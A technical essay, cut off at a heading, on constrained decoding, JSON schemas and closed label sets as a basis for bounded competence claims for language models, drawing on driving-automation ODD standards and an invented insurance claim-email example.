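# Fixed schemas, closed label sets and bounded competence claims for language models

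## What is a competence claim, and what would one look like for a language model?

A competence claim is a statement that a system does a named task, under named conditions, with an error rate below a named bound. Makers of self-driving cars have to support such claims before they can put a vehicle on the road without a driver. A general-purpose large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, comes with no such claim. Yet businesses often use these models for narrow work, such as sorting mail or copying figures out of documents, and they tend to restrict the model by making it fill in a fixed form, choose from a fixed list, or take its input in one prescribed format. How far these restrictions make a competence claim possible depends on which parts of the claim each one supplies and which parts still depend on the model's behaviour. This section starts with cars because engineers there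 have written the parts down.

### The parts of a vehicle's claim

Most of the vocabulary comes from SAE International's *J3016* (2021), an engineering standard that grades driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). A system at Level 3 or above performs the whole driving task while it is engaged, and is called an automated driving system. Its operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of operating conditions its makers specifically designed it for. These can include weather, geography, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic and road. One example in the standard is a vehicle that operates only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Another is a truck that collects parts at a sea port and takes them by a prescribed route to a distribution centre 30 miles away.

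The limits depend partly on what the vehicle can perceive and partly on what it can do. In *Defining the operating environment*, guidance from the University of York, Hawkins notes that cameras may work poorly in bright sunlight at an oblique angle, so the ODD has to mention lighting. Water or ice lengthens the stopping distance, so it also has to mention the road surface. If the maker cannot demonstrate enough safety within the original conditions, Hawkins recommends restricting them further.

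The claim also specifies a task. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (ISO and SAE International, 2021), a technically equivalent edition of J3016, divides driving into steering, accelerating and braking, detecting and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to other road users. The task excludes choosing the destination and scheduling the trip. The claim covers the whole task throughout the ODD. According to a European Union regulation on driver assistance, published in EUR-Lex, only an automated driving system can manage every situation reasonably expected in its ODD without further input from the driver.

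In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, which gave the bound on failure its first international wording. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and that its manufacturer must demonstrate that it poses no unreasonable risk. One of the instruments is still a draft. Under a United Nations notice (2026), it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months of 30 July 2026. To turn the comparison with human drivers into a number, someone must measure how often competent drivers fail on the same roads. The bound must also hold after release. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft rules, describes manufacturers' duty to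 monitor vehicles in service and to investigate and report safety-relevant occurrences.

Conditions change during a trip, so the claim needs two further parts. Hawkins requires the maker to show that the vehicle detects when the conditions no longer hold, and that it then reaches a safe state, either by handing control back to a human driver or by achieving a minimal risk condition. SAE International uses that term for a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Detection can be a matter of degree. In one of the standard's examples, a Level 3 highway system that needs visible lane lines uses a digital map or the vehicle ahead to get past a short stretch of faded paint, and calls on the human only if the lines stay obscured for longer. The fallback may depend on that human at Level 3, but a Level 4 system must be able to perform it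 alone. ISO and SAE International add that driving and falling back are distinct functions and that a system able to perform one may not be able to perform the other, so a maker needs evidence for both.

A competence claim for a Level 4 robotaxi could combine all of these parts. The vehicle might offer rides in a geo-fenced city centre (an area with a boundary on its digital map) as long as there is no snow. Its task is all of the driving between pick-up and drop-off. Its bound might be that it crashes no more often per mile than a competent human driver does on those streets. It checks its position against the map and checks its sensor readings for snow. If snow begins to fall or a component fails, it turns on its hazard lights, pulls over to the shoulder, parks and summons help.

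### Why an unrestricted language model has none of them

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word, from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 entries. The model takes an input text, called the prompt, and computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Software picks one token using those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the process repeats until the reply is complete. The prompt usually contains both the developer's instructions and the material to work on, such as a customer's email, and the model receives them as a single sequence of tokens.

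This procedure puts no limit on the prompt, which could be a contract, a page of Finnish or a string of typing errors. The standard for describing ODDs, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, treats the ODD of a Level 5 vehicle as unlimited. An unrestricted language model is like such a vehicle in some ways, but the vehicle still has one task, driving. Developers train a language model to predict the next token across a vast body of text, and then to respond helpfully to requests of every sort, so there is no single task at which it ought to be competent. The range of replies is just as open, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 different sequences of only 100 tokens.

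Without a specified task and population of inputs, we cannot state a bound on a language model's failure rate. The numerator of an error rate counts wrong outputs, and whether an output is wrong depends on the task. The same paragraph may be a fair summary of an insurance policy and poor advice on whether to sue the insurer. The denominator counts cases, which have to be drawn from some population of inputs. A benchmark supplies both the task and the population, but only for its own questions.

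Without a defined boundary, a system cannot detect when it has crossed one. A safe fallback is also harder to specify for a language model than for a self-driving car. The car can park, which is a tolerable end to almost any trip. A model can refuse or say that it does not know, but whether that is safe depends on who needed the answer and why.

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) proposed extending the ODD from cars to AI systems generally. She argued that most assessments audited a model's general properties without asking where people would use it, and that without a defined operational envelope, general models had so many applications, each with its own risks, that evaluating them was "intractable". She pointed to aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design against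 specific airworthiness requirements and have no standard procedure for a "generic" vehicle. On this view, evaluators should assess the risks of each intended use separately, and need not wait until they can assess a model on every conceivable task.

Khlaaf's ODD has five headings: the domain of application, the people involved, the "vector" through which harm could come (such as training data or an interface), protected characteristics such as age and disability, and the assets at stake. Developers and auditors are meant to look for hazards under each heading. That is useful, but it doesn't determine whether a given case falls within the conditions, which the robotaxi can check with a map.

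Khlaaf was also sceptical about the bound. Hardware components fail at random, at rates engineers can measure, whereas software fails systematically, from causes that only a design change can remove. Machine learning adds a further difficulty, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn. Khlaaf concluded that engineers cannot quantify the failures of such systems as they have for control equipment. If she is right about the cause, an error rate measured for a language model depends on both the model and the mix of inputs in the test, so a different mix may give a different rate. This makes it more important for a competence claim to state its conditions precisely. Even with a sound bound, the claim would not establish safety in her sense of the word, since a system can do exactly what its makers intended and still cause harm.

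The idea has spread since then. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, note that the European Union's aviation safety agency now defines the ODD for any AI-based system, and that other fields are following cars and aviation. They also explain that an ODD is hard to write and often incomplete, because experts can often state the range of a single parameter, such as an aircraft's altitude, but how parameters depend on one another may be almost impossible to define beforehand. Their own method computes the ODD from recorded data, representing each operating condition as a point in a space of continuous parameters. Text has no such obvious parameters. We can measure an email's length and identify its language, but these aren't enough to tell whether a model will interpret it correctly.

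### Four ways to confine a model

Since the conditions are so hard to describe, developers who want a narrower system usually start with the output. A schema is a machine-readable description of the fields an output must have and the type of value each may hold. Developers commonly write schemas in JSON Schema, a notation for describing data in JSON (a widely used text format that stores information as named fields with values). The schema can limit any field to a closed label set, which is a finite list of permitted values, known in JSON Schema as an enum. Software can enforce the schema by constrained decoding, which means blocking every token that would break the schema before picking the next token.

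An output is schema-valid if it conforms to its schema, even if its values are wrong. For example, a record that gives the wrong date in the right format is schema-valid. Value accuracy is the share of fields whose values are correct.

Four kinds of restriction are common in practice. In classification, the model returns one label from a closed set, as when it marks a message as a complaint or an enquiry. In extraction, it takes particular values from a longer text and puts them into the fields of a schema. The fields are fixed, but a name or an amount may take any of a huge number of values. With a fixed action list, the model selects an entry and conventional software carries it out. The developer can add a guard, which is ordinary code that checks the proposed action against fixed rules before the software carries it out. A closed input format restricts what the model receives. Instead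 of free text, it might receive the contents of a web form with a date picker and a drop-down menu.

A competence claim for a car begins with the conditions in which it operates. Of these restrictions on language models, only the closed input format limits the operating conditions. Classification, extraction and action lists all narrow the task, and they make errors countable because an evaluator can compare a label or a date with the correct one.

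### An insurer's claim emails

An insurer uses a language model to handle the emails in which customers report a loss. (The insurer and its figures are invented.) For each email, the model extracts three values (policy_number, incident_date and amount) and assigns one label from the set motor, home, travel, injury and other. It then picks one of four actions: open_file creates a new claim file, request_document sends the customer a standard letter asking for a missing document, route_to_human puts the email in a claims handler's queue, and close_duplicate closes the email as a repeat of a claim already on file.

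A customer writes that someone hit her parked car on 3 March 2026, gives her policy number, and adds that the garage wants 1,150 pounds for the repair. The pipeline should return this record:

```
{
  "policy_number": "M-204518",
  "incident_date": "2026-03-03",
  "amount": 1150,
  "label": "motor",
  "action": "open_file"
}
```

The label and action together have only twenty possible combinations, and an evaluator who has the email can mark each of the five entries right or wrong. The email is still free text. The insurer could restrict the input too by replacing the email address with a web form, though this would be less convenient for customers who would rather write.

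The operator would like to be able to make the following claim.

- Conditions: The email is in English, comes from a policyholder, concerns a single incident, and states the facts in the body of the message and not in an attachment. The claim holds for one configuration, meaning the exact model version, prompt, schema, decoding settings and surrounding code.
- Task: The pipeline fills the three fields with the values that the email states, assigns the label that a trained claims handler would assign, and picks the action that the insurer's written procedure prescribes.
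- Bound on failure: At most 2 in 100 such emails end with an error in any field, label or action, and at most 1 in 1,000 ends with a genuine new claim closed as a duplicate.
- Detection: The pipeline recognises an email outside the conditions, such as a lawyer's letter, a message in Polish or a report of two separate accidents, before it takes any other action on it.
- Fallback: It then picks route_to_human and changes nothing else, and the email waits until a claims handler has read it.

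The operator might prefer a bound closer to the one for cars, for example that the pipeline makes no more mistakes than a trained claims handler. It would then have to measure its own staff's error rate on the same mail. In this claim, route_to_human is both the correct action for some difficult emails inside the conditions and the fallback for every email outside them. Good results in one role are no evidence about the other, as with driving and pulling over.

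## What does constrained decoding guarantee?

The insurer's claims software can read the model's record only if it contains all five entries, with the right names and types of value. The simplest way to get such a record is to describe it in the prompt and ask for JSON. GDELT Project's *Using Gemini 2.5's Structured Outputs To Enforce Consistent Stable JSON Output* reports that when a group that monitors news coverage around the world did this, up to half of the JSON objects were invalid with some prompts, and the group kept writing clean-up routines to salvage them. The group found the output "nearly flawless" once it began sending a schema for Google's software to enforce, though this is one user's impression, without a count.

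Asking for JSON in the prompt only changes the model's probabilities. This makes JSON more likely but leaves every token possible at each step, while constrained decoding rules some tokens out.

### From a schema to permitted tokens

Before the model writes anything, a program called an engine compiles the schema into an automaton, an abstract machine that reads text one character at a time and tracks what may come next. *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023), the paper behind the open-source engine Outlines, uses a finite-state machine. This has a limited number of states, rules for moving between them as it reads each character, and accepting states, which it reaches when the text so far is complete and valid. For the insurer's label field, the machine starts in a state where it can read m, h, t, i or o, the first letters of the five labels. If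 it reads m, only o may follow, and so on until it has read "motor", when only a closing quotation mark may follow.

Since a model produces tokens rather than single characters, the engine runs every token in the vocabulary through the machine from each state and lists the ones the machine can read. It also has to leave out any token that leads to what *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) calls a dead state, from which the machine can't reach an accepting state. Otherwise the model could start an output that it has no valid way to finish.

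Willard and Louf illustrate this with a machine for decimal numbers and a toy vocabulary of five tokens: "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". At the start, the engine blocks only "A". If the software picks ".2", the number has its decimal point, so the engine now blocks "." and ".2" as well, which leaves "42" and "1". The method is fast because Outlines prepares these lists in advance and looks one up at each step. A rival library at the time went through the model's whole vocabulary of 50,257 tokens at every step.

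A finite-state machine cannot handle brackets nested to any depth, because it cannot count how many are still open. *XGrammar* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) therefore compiles the schema into a context-free grammar, a set of rules that can refer to one another and to themselves, so that a list may contain a list. The matching automaton keeps a stack, a record of everything still open. The stack can grow without limit, so no engine can prepare a list of tokens for every situation. XGrammar prepares lists for the tokens it can check from the current position in the grammar alone, and checks the rest while the model is running. With Llama 3.1 and the JSON grammar, 1,134 of about 128,000 tokens had to be checked this way, and further preparation reduced that to 120. Dong and colleagues reported cutting the time per token by a factor of up to 100 compared with existing engines. They did not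 invent masking, and they cite work on constrained decoding from as early as 2019. A successor, *XGrammar-2* (2026), is meant for agents, models that call other software during a task.

### Masking the label field

Suppose the model has written everything up to the opening quotation mark of the label. It now gives each token t in its vocabulary a probability p(t). The engine supplies a mask m(t), which is 1 for a permitted token and 0 for any other. The software then picks the next token from the new probabilities q(t):

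```
q(t) = m(t) × p(t) / Z

Z = the sum of m(u) × p(u) over every token u in the vocabulary
```

Multiplying by the mask gives every blocked token a probability of zero. The feasible mass, Z, is the total probability the model gives at this step to the tokens the schema permits. Dividing by Z, or renormalising, makes the remaining probabilities add up to one again.

The table applies this to two emails, using invented probabilities and assuming that each label is a single token. The first email is the one about the parked car. In the second, a customer asks the insurer to note her new address, which isn't a claim.

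| Token | Parked car: p | Parked car: q | New address: p | New address: q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| motor | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| home | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.010 | 0.50 |
| travel | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.0005 | 0.025 |
| injury | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.0005 | 0.025 |
| other | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.008 | 0.40 |
| all blocked tokens | 0.50 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| feasible mass Z | 0.50 | | 0.02 | |

For the parked car, suppose most of the blocked half of the probability was on "car" and "vehicle". The mask would then only have replaced the model's word with the insurer's word for the same thing. For the new address, the model gave 98% of its probability to tokens outside the list, such as "address" or "none". After renormalising, "home" leads with 0.50, and the claims software receives the same label in the same format as it would for a burst pipe. The record doesn't show that the allowed labels had only 2% of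 the probability before renormalising.

Renormalising divides every permitted token's probability by the same number, so their ranking doesn't change. If "home" was more probable than "other" before masking, it still is afterwards. The mask removes answers that the insurer's software could not use, but it adds no information about which of the remaining five is right.

### The guarantee and why it holds

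If the automaton accepts exactly the texts that the schema allows, every completed output is schema-valid, because the engine permits the special token that ends the text only in an accepting state. A valid ending also stays possible throughout generation, because generation starts in a state from which one can be reached and each permitted token leads to another such state.

This argument assumes nothing about the model, the prompt or the input, so it would hold even for a model with random weights. Unlike a measured error rate, the guarantee does not depend on the mix of emails. It applies to a clear report of a car accident, a lawyer's letter and an email in Polish. If the task were only to produce schema-valid records, the insurer's competence claim could cover every input, with an error rate of zero for completed outputs.

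The guarantee holds whatever the model does, so it is no evidence that the record is right. All twenty combinations of label and action are schema-valid, including those that close a genuine new claim as a duplicate. In their own demonstration, Willard and Louf asked GPT-2, a small and old model, in what year the linguist Noam Chomsky was born. Without constraints, it gave a rambling answer that placed the birth "in about 1895" near Paris. When its output had to be 19 followed by two digits, it answered 1952, although Chomsky was born in 1928.

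A stricter schema can exclude some wrong values. The insurer could require a policy number to be a letter, a hyphen and six digits. That would block a telephone number, but not another customer's policy number. A date pattern of four digits, two digits and two digits would also allow 31 February.

The guarantee also covers only completed outputs. The engine ensures that a valid ending remains possible, but not that the model reaches it. JSON allows any number of spaces and line breaks between its elements, so a model can keep producing them forever without violating the syntax. OpenAI's developer guide, *Structured outputs*, warns of this for JSON mode, an older setting that enforces JSON syntax but no particular schema. If the prompt doesn't ask for JSON, the model may produce whitespace until it reaches the token limit.

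With JSON mode, the developer also has to check that the right fields are present. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) compared the options on a benchmark of 100 written instructions, each with a schema and a correct answer. For every model tested, enforcing the schema beat enforcing only JSON syntax, which beat no constraint. The evaluation excluded one instruction because its reference answer was a copy of the schema, which is valid JSON but not a usable answer.

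### What providers promise

Most businesses do not run their own engine. They send the schema to a provider along with the prompt, so they get the provider's version of the guarantee. OpenAI tells developers that its models will "always generate responses that adhere to your supplied JSON Schema", then lists exceptions further down. Anthropic's guide for Claude, *Structured outputs*, claims compliance "in most cases". Google announced in *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* that its feature can "guarantee adherence to a specific schema". Google's more cautious documentation, also titled *Structured outputs*, describes the output as syntactically correct JSON and advises developers to always validate the values and to prepare for output that follows the schema but is semantically wrong.

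The first exception is a refusal. Providers train their models to decline some requests for safety reasons, and a refusal need not fit the schema. In its launch announcement, *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, OpenAI guaranteed valid JSON only if the model did not refuse and nothing cut the response short. OpenAI puts refusals in a separate field so that software can detect them. Anthropic marks them with a stop reason, but the request still returns the status code for success and the customer pays for the tokens. An insurer that checks only the status code could mistake a refusal for a record. An email that describes an assault in detail might conceivably cause a refusal.

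A response can also hit the token limit, which the developer sets to control cost and delay, leaving the record incomplete. Both OpenAI and Anthropic report the truncation in the response, and Anthropic advises trying again with a higher limit. The insurer's record has five short entries, so this would rarely happen unless the model got stuck in a loop.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each support a different part of JSON Schema. If the insurer wants to require that the amount is at least zero, OpenAI and Google can enforce that minimum, but Anthropic returns an error. Anthropic also rejects limits on string length and schemas that refer to themselves. Its developer libraries can convert such a schema into one it accepts, but the unsupported constraints are then checked only after the response is finished. OpenAI makes every field compulsory, so a developer who expects some values to be missing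 has to allow null.

Providers also limit the size and complexity of schemas. OpenAI allows up to 5,000 fields, ten levels of nesting and 1,000 enum values in a schema. Anthropic allows at most 24 optional parameters in a request, because each one roughly doubles part of the grammar, and stops compiling after 180 seconds. Google says only that it may reject very large or deeply nested schemas. The insurer's schema is tiny by these standards. A rejected schema does little harm because the developer finds out before any customer's email is involved.

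According to its documentation, Anthropic also does not guarantee the capitalisation of enum values. If the list contains "Conversation topic 3", the model may return "Conversation Topic 3", and the response finishes normally, with no error or special stop reason. Anthropic says this typically happens to the first letter of a word after a space, so the insurer's single-word, lower-case labels are at little risk. Software that compares labels case-sensitively would fail to recognise the altered one, and Anthropic advises ignoring case.

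Finally, engines can have bugs, like any software. Users on the OpenAI Developer Community forum have reported endless newline characters, garbage tokens at the end of text values, and schemas that OpenAI used to accept and then rejected without notice. These complaints are unverified. If they are accurate, the garbage tokens would not breach the schema, since a plain text field accepts any text. The rejected schemas would be a different problem, because the provider would have changed the configuration without the operator doing anything.

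### How many real schemas do the engines handle?

The guarantee depends on the automaton matching the schema exactly. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) examines how often six engines come close to this: the open-source Guidance, Outlines, XGrammar and llama.cpp's engine, and proprietary engines from OpenAI and Google. Its 9,558 schemas come from public code repositories, configuration files for the Kubernetes server software, the Washington Post's interfaces and other sources.

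Geng and colleagues distinguish an engine's declared coverage, the share of schemas it accepts without an error or a crash, from its empirical coverage, the share for which it produced valid output in their tests. The compliance rate is empirical coverage divided by declared coverage, and it estimates how far a developer can trust an engine that has accepted a schema. Ideally we would know an engine's true coverage, the share of schemas for which it permits every valid output and no invalid one, but Geng and colleagues could not measure this because a schema typically allows infinitely many outputs.

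The best engine supported twice as many of the schemas as the worst. Guidance had the highest empirical coverage on six of the eight groups of schemas that Geng and colleagues tested, and llama.cpp on the other two. The proprietary engines came last on all but one group, though their compliance rates were very high. The researchers infer that the companies had chosen to support only the features they could enforce reliably. Outlines had a lower compliance rate, mainly because it ran out of time. The tests allowed 40 seconds to compile a schema and 40 more to generate the output, but some common features, including enum, could take Outlines up to ten minutes. A model without any engine had the lowest compliance rate, although it did acceptably on the easier schemas.

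These results date from January 2025, and all of the engines may have improved since. They are also based on one output per schema, which a small Llama model generated for the open-source engines. One valid output does not prove that an engine would block every invalid output or permit every valid one. Wrongly blocked valid outputs are easy to overlook. If an engine wrongly allowed only whole numbers in the amount field, it could not output the correct amount for a repair bill of 1,150.50 pounds. It would output 1150 or a less accurate number, and the record would still pass validation.

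Constrained decoding can be faster than unconstrained decoding. On schemas for function calls, Guidance took a median of 6.4 milliseconds per token, against 15.4 for the same model without constraints. Guidance is faster because a schema often allows only one continuation, which the engine can insert without running the model. In the insurer's record, this applies to all the field names and most of the punctuation. But Outlines took about 30 milliseconds per token on the same schemas, after 3.5 seconds of compiling.

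### Checking afterwards instead

A developer can also let the model write freely and then check the result. A validator, a short piece of conventional code, compares the record with the schema. If the record fails, the pipeline returns the error message to the model for another attempt. *Good-Enough Structured Generation*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, compared this method with constrained decoding on 9,558 real-world schemas (presumably the JSONSchemaBench collection, which has the same number). Popular constrained-decoding engines covered as few as 50% of the schemas. Validation with feedback covered 95% and typically took one to three extra seconds per schema.

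The paper gives several reasons for the gap. Engines based on context-free grammars cannot enforce rules that make the validity of one part depend on the content of another, such as a rule that all items in a list must be different. Some schemas need an unmanageable number of states. A single token can also span more than one element of the grammar, such as the quotation mark that closes one value and the comma before the next. A validator avoids these problems because it checks the whole text at once. However, the comparison may favor validation, as the paper acknowledges, because models have seen a great deal of JSON in training. A model might need many more attempts to get an obscure format right.

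The 50% and 95% figures are less important to the insurer than they look, because they are percentages of schemas and the insurer has only one. It can test whether its engine supports that schema before putting the pipeline into service. If the engine does, the thousands of schemas it cannot handle are irrelevant to the insurer.

The claims software must receive only valid records, and a validator ensures this regardless of how the model produced them. Neither a validator nor constrained decoding can ensure that every email yields a valid record, since every attempt may fail validation, and constrained decoding is still subject to refusals and truncation. It is therefore sensible to use both. The engine makes invalid records rare, the validator catches the rest (a wrongly capitalised label, for instance), and any email that still has no valid record goes to a claims handler. The operator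 can then promise that every record entering the claims software is schema-valid without having to trust the provider's engine.

### Valid records with the wrong content

In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) scored the validity of outputs separately from their content. The study tested five small open models, with between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), on 14 tasks such as writing JSON to a schema, extracting data from a receipt and calling functions. Each model did every task once unconstrained, once with Outlines and once with XGrammar.

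Without constrained decoding, the five models produced schema-valid output on 11 to 14 of the 14 tasks (78.6% to 100%). With either engine, all five reached 100%, as they should if the engines work. Content accuracy, which Chavan scores from 0 to 1, also improved, but the weaker models still scored below 1.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Schema-valid, unconstrained | Content accuracy, unconstrained | Content accuracy, Outlines | Content accuracy, XGrammar |
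|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 | 92.9% | 0.871 | 0.929 | 0.943 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.0 | 78.6% | 0.771 | 0.929 | 0.986 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.0 | 78.6% | 0.777 | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 | 92.9% | 0.929 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.0 | 100% | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

Much of the improvement came from answers that were wrong only in form. On the receipt task, two models wrote prices as text ("4.98" or "$4.98") where the schema required a number. The engines blocked the opening quotation mark, so the models wrote numbers instead, and the score rose from 0 to 1. Larger experiments disagree on whether constraints help or harm in general.

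Another task called for two function calls, one to search the web and one to send an email. Qwen3-0.6B made only the first, with or without an engine. The schema asked for a list of at least one call, so a list of one was valid. This single omission accounts for the model's entire remaining shortfall under XGrammar: it lost 0.8 of a point on that task, which is 0.057 when spread over 14. A schema that demanded at least two calls would have forced the model to write another, though not necessarily the right one. (Anthropic's service would not have accepted that schema, since it supports a minimum list length of 0 or 1 only.)

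Llama-3.2-1B made both calls under XGrammar and received full marks, but the body of its email read only "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." Credit depended on calling the right functions and supplying the required parameters, whatever those parameters contained. So even Chavan's measure of content partly measures form, and 0.986 overstates how well that model did. The insurer would have the same problem if it tested its pipeline by counting filled-in fields.

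Chavan also varied the temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is, and found that the unconstrained models' failures persisted. This makes simple retrying less promising. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of being invalid, three attempts would all fail only once in a thousand cases. But when a failure comes from how a model processes a particular task, later attempts are likely to fail too, so it probably helps to describe the error in the next prompt.

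The evidence is weak in places. Chavan designed the tasks by hand, and there are only 14, so one failure moves a model's validity by seven percentage points. The models are far smaller than those commercial providers offer. Qwen3-4B scored 1.000 without help, so the tasks are too easy for us to learn much about stronger models from them.

Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.929 with Outlines and 0.986 with XGrammar on the same tasks and schemas, and both engines kept every record valid. Chavan had the software always choose the most likely permitted token, so two engines with identical masks should have produced identical records, barring rounding errors. The engines must have permitted different tokens somewhere, perhaps in their treatment of spaces. An operator who switches engines can keep the guarantee of schema-validity but has to measure value accuracy again, whatever the size of the model.

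## Does forcing a format make the answers worse?

Constrained decoding improved the scores of Chavan's small models, mostly by correcting formatting errors. Other researchers have measured large drops in scores on problems that take several steps, and they disagree about whether the mask causes them. The insurer would gain little from valid records if the mask made the labels less accurate.

### The dispute of 2024

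In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B. The models answered questions in ordinary prose, in prose that they then converted to a format such as JSON, directly in a format that the prompt requested, or in JSON mode. Accuracy generally fell as the restriction tightened on three reasoning tasks, including GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, and Last Letter, which asks models to join the last letters of several words.

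On classification tasks, by contrast, JSON mode did about as well as the looser methods and sometimes better, for instance when Gemini 1.5 Flash had to choose which of 49 diseases a patient had. Tam and colleagues suggest that narrowing the possible answers reduced mistakes in choosing among them.

Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean* (November 2024) on behalf of .txt, the company that develops Outlines. His main complaint was that the structured and unstructured runs used unequal prompts, so format was not the only difference between them. According to Castillo's blog post *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024), Kurt argued that most of the performance loss for Llama 3 8B came from poor prompting, unfair comparisons and misuse of a language model to extract the answers. Castillo found this very compelling but, as his title indicates, still thought structured outputs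 could do harm.

Kurt's company makes an engine, so it has an interest in the matter, but some of Tam and colleagues' own figures support Kurt. Claude 3 Haiku scored 87% on GSM8K when the prompt asked for JSON and 23% when it also specified a schema. The paper reports a 60% parsing-error rate for that model on GSM8K in JSON, so much of the drop may come from answers that could not be extracted. Tam and colleagues later tested GPT-4o mini with OpenAI's enforced schemas. It scored 91.7% on GSM8K, compared with 94.6% in prose, and scored slightly higher with the schemas than in prose on Last Letter.

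### Distortion from low feasible mass

In 2026, two groups offered mathematical arguments that seem to contradict each other. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, blame the mask. They measure its effect by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence between the masked distribution q and the model's own distribution p depends only on the feasible mass Z:

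```
distortion at step t:            KL(q || p) = log(1 / Z_t)

distortion of the whole output:  the average, over masked outputs, of
                                 log(1/Z_1) + log(1/Z_2) + ... + log(1/Z_T)
```

If the format permits every token the model might have written, Z is 1 and the distortion is zero. Using natural logarithms, the distortion is 0.69 for the label of the parked-car email, where Z was 0.50, and 3.9 for the label of the new-address email, where Z was 0.02.

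Much of the sum can come from punctuation. Reddy and colleagues give the example of a model that has to answer "If 3(2x-1) = 81, what is x?" with a JSON object containing only the answer. Without the constraint, the model would probably begin with a word such as "Ok", so the opening brace has a probability near zero. The engine forces the brace, then the quotation marks and the field name, and the model has to continue from text that it would hardly ever have produced. It answers 27, which is the value of 2x-1. The correct answer is 14. The format also left no room for working, so this example doesn't show whether the forced text or the lack of working caused the error.

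The paper links distortion to accuracy through Pinsker's inequality. If D is the total distortion, masking can raise or lower the share of outputs that are both correct and valid by at most the square root of D/2. This bound is uninformative once D reaches 2, because no share can change by more than 1. The single label token of the new-address email has a distortion above 2. High distortion therefore allows a large loss but does not imply one. The mask is also meant to cause some distortion, since the model would often write something invalid without it.

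Reddy and colleagues' remedy is to draft first and constrain afterwards. The model writes a free draft, and then the same model or another one writes the record under the mask, with the draft in its prompt. After a draft that ends with the answer, a JSON object is a much more likely continuation, so the feasible mass rises. On GSM8K, a model with 1 billion parameters improved from 15.2% to 39.0%, counting only answers that were both correct and valid. Across six models and four datasets, the paper reports an average increase from 32.9% to 43.5%. (Its individual results average 44.0%.)

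Drafting also lets the model use more tokens. To control for this, the researchers gave both methods the same total number of tokens on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Drafting still scored higher, by 9.4 points for the 1-billion-parameter model but by only 3.4 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had gained 23 points without the control. So part of the benefit probably comes from the extra length.

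### Why masking cannot make the right answer less likely

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that masking does no harm if the prompt, the expected format and the reasoning before the answer all stay the same. Let Y be the correct answer, made up of tokens s_1 to s_T. The probability that the model writes it is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the mask divides each of them by the feasible mass at that step:

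```
without the mask:  P(Y)      = p(s_1) × p(s_2) × ... × p(s_T)

with the mask:     P_mask(Y) = P(Y) / (Z_1 × Z_2 × ... × Z_T)
```

Every Z is greater than 0 and at most 1, so their product is too, and dividing the correct answer's probability by it cannot make that probability smaller. If the mask removes any token with nonzero probability on the path to the correct answer, that answer becomes strictly more likely. Reddy and colleagues treat a small Z as a sign of damage, but in this proof a small Z on that path raises the correct answer's probability, because the mask moves probability from the blocked tokens to the permitted ones.

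A similar argument applies to software that always picks the most likely token. If it would have written the correct, valid answer without a mask, every token in that answer was already the most likely choice at its step. Each one is still the most likely after the engine blocks some of the other tokens, so the mask doesn't change the answer.

The proof requires the schema to permit the correct answer, because masking otherwise reduces that answer's probability to zero. It also requires that a correct answer in the wrong format count as wrong. Otherwise the mask blocks some correct answers along with wrong ones, and the total probability of a correct answer can fall.

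Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Ten solved the problems, and the eleventh only extracted answers from other models' text. With the same prompt and expected format, the masked runs almost always matched or beat the unmasked ones. On Last Letter, Llama 3 8B reasoned freely and then gave its answer in JSON. Enforcing the JSON left its accuracy at 53.6%, but also requiring exactly four letters raised it to 71.0%. In one response, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a, then answered "oya". Under the length rule, the answer became "oyaa". Developers can only get such gains if they know something about the answer in advance.

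In the test closest to the insurer's label field, four models classified film reviews as positive or negative. Restricting the output to those two labels left accuracy unchanged for three models and raised it by 0.2 points for the fourth. When the researchers kept the same prompt but allowed only other words, such as "Good" and "Bad", accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points. An insurer should therefore use exactly the same labels in its prompt and its schema.

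The second condition accounts for some of the largest gains. On GSM8K, Gemma 2 9B scored 0% when the prompt asked for JSON and 86.7% when the mask enforced it. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Isn't Usable*, found the likely reason in their own tests of the same model. It got 88.4% of the answers right but wrapped every JSON object in a code fence, a pair of markers that chat software uses to display code, so a strict parser rejected them all. Three lines of code could have removed the fences. The mask made the answers usable, but it is very unlikely to have improved the model's arithmetic.

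### How both results can hold

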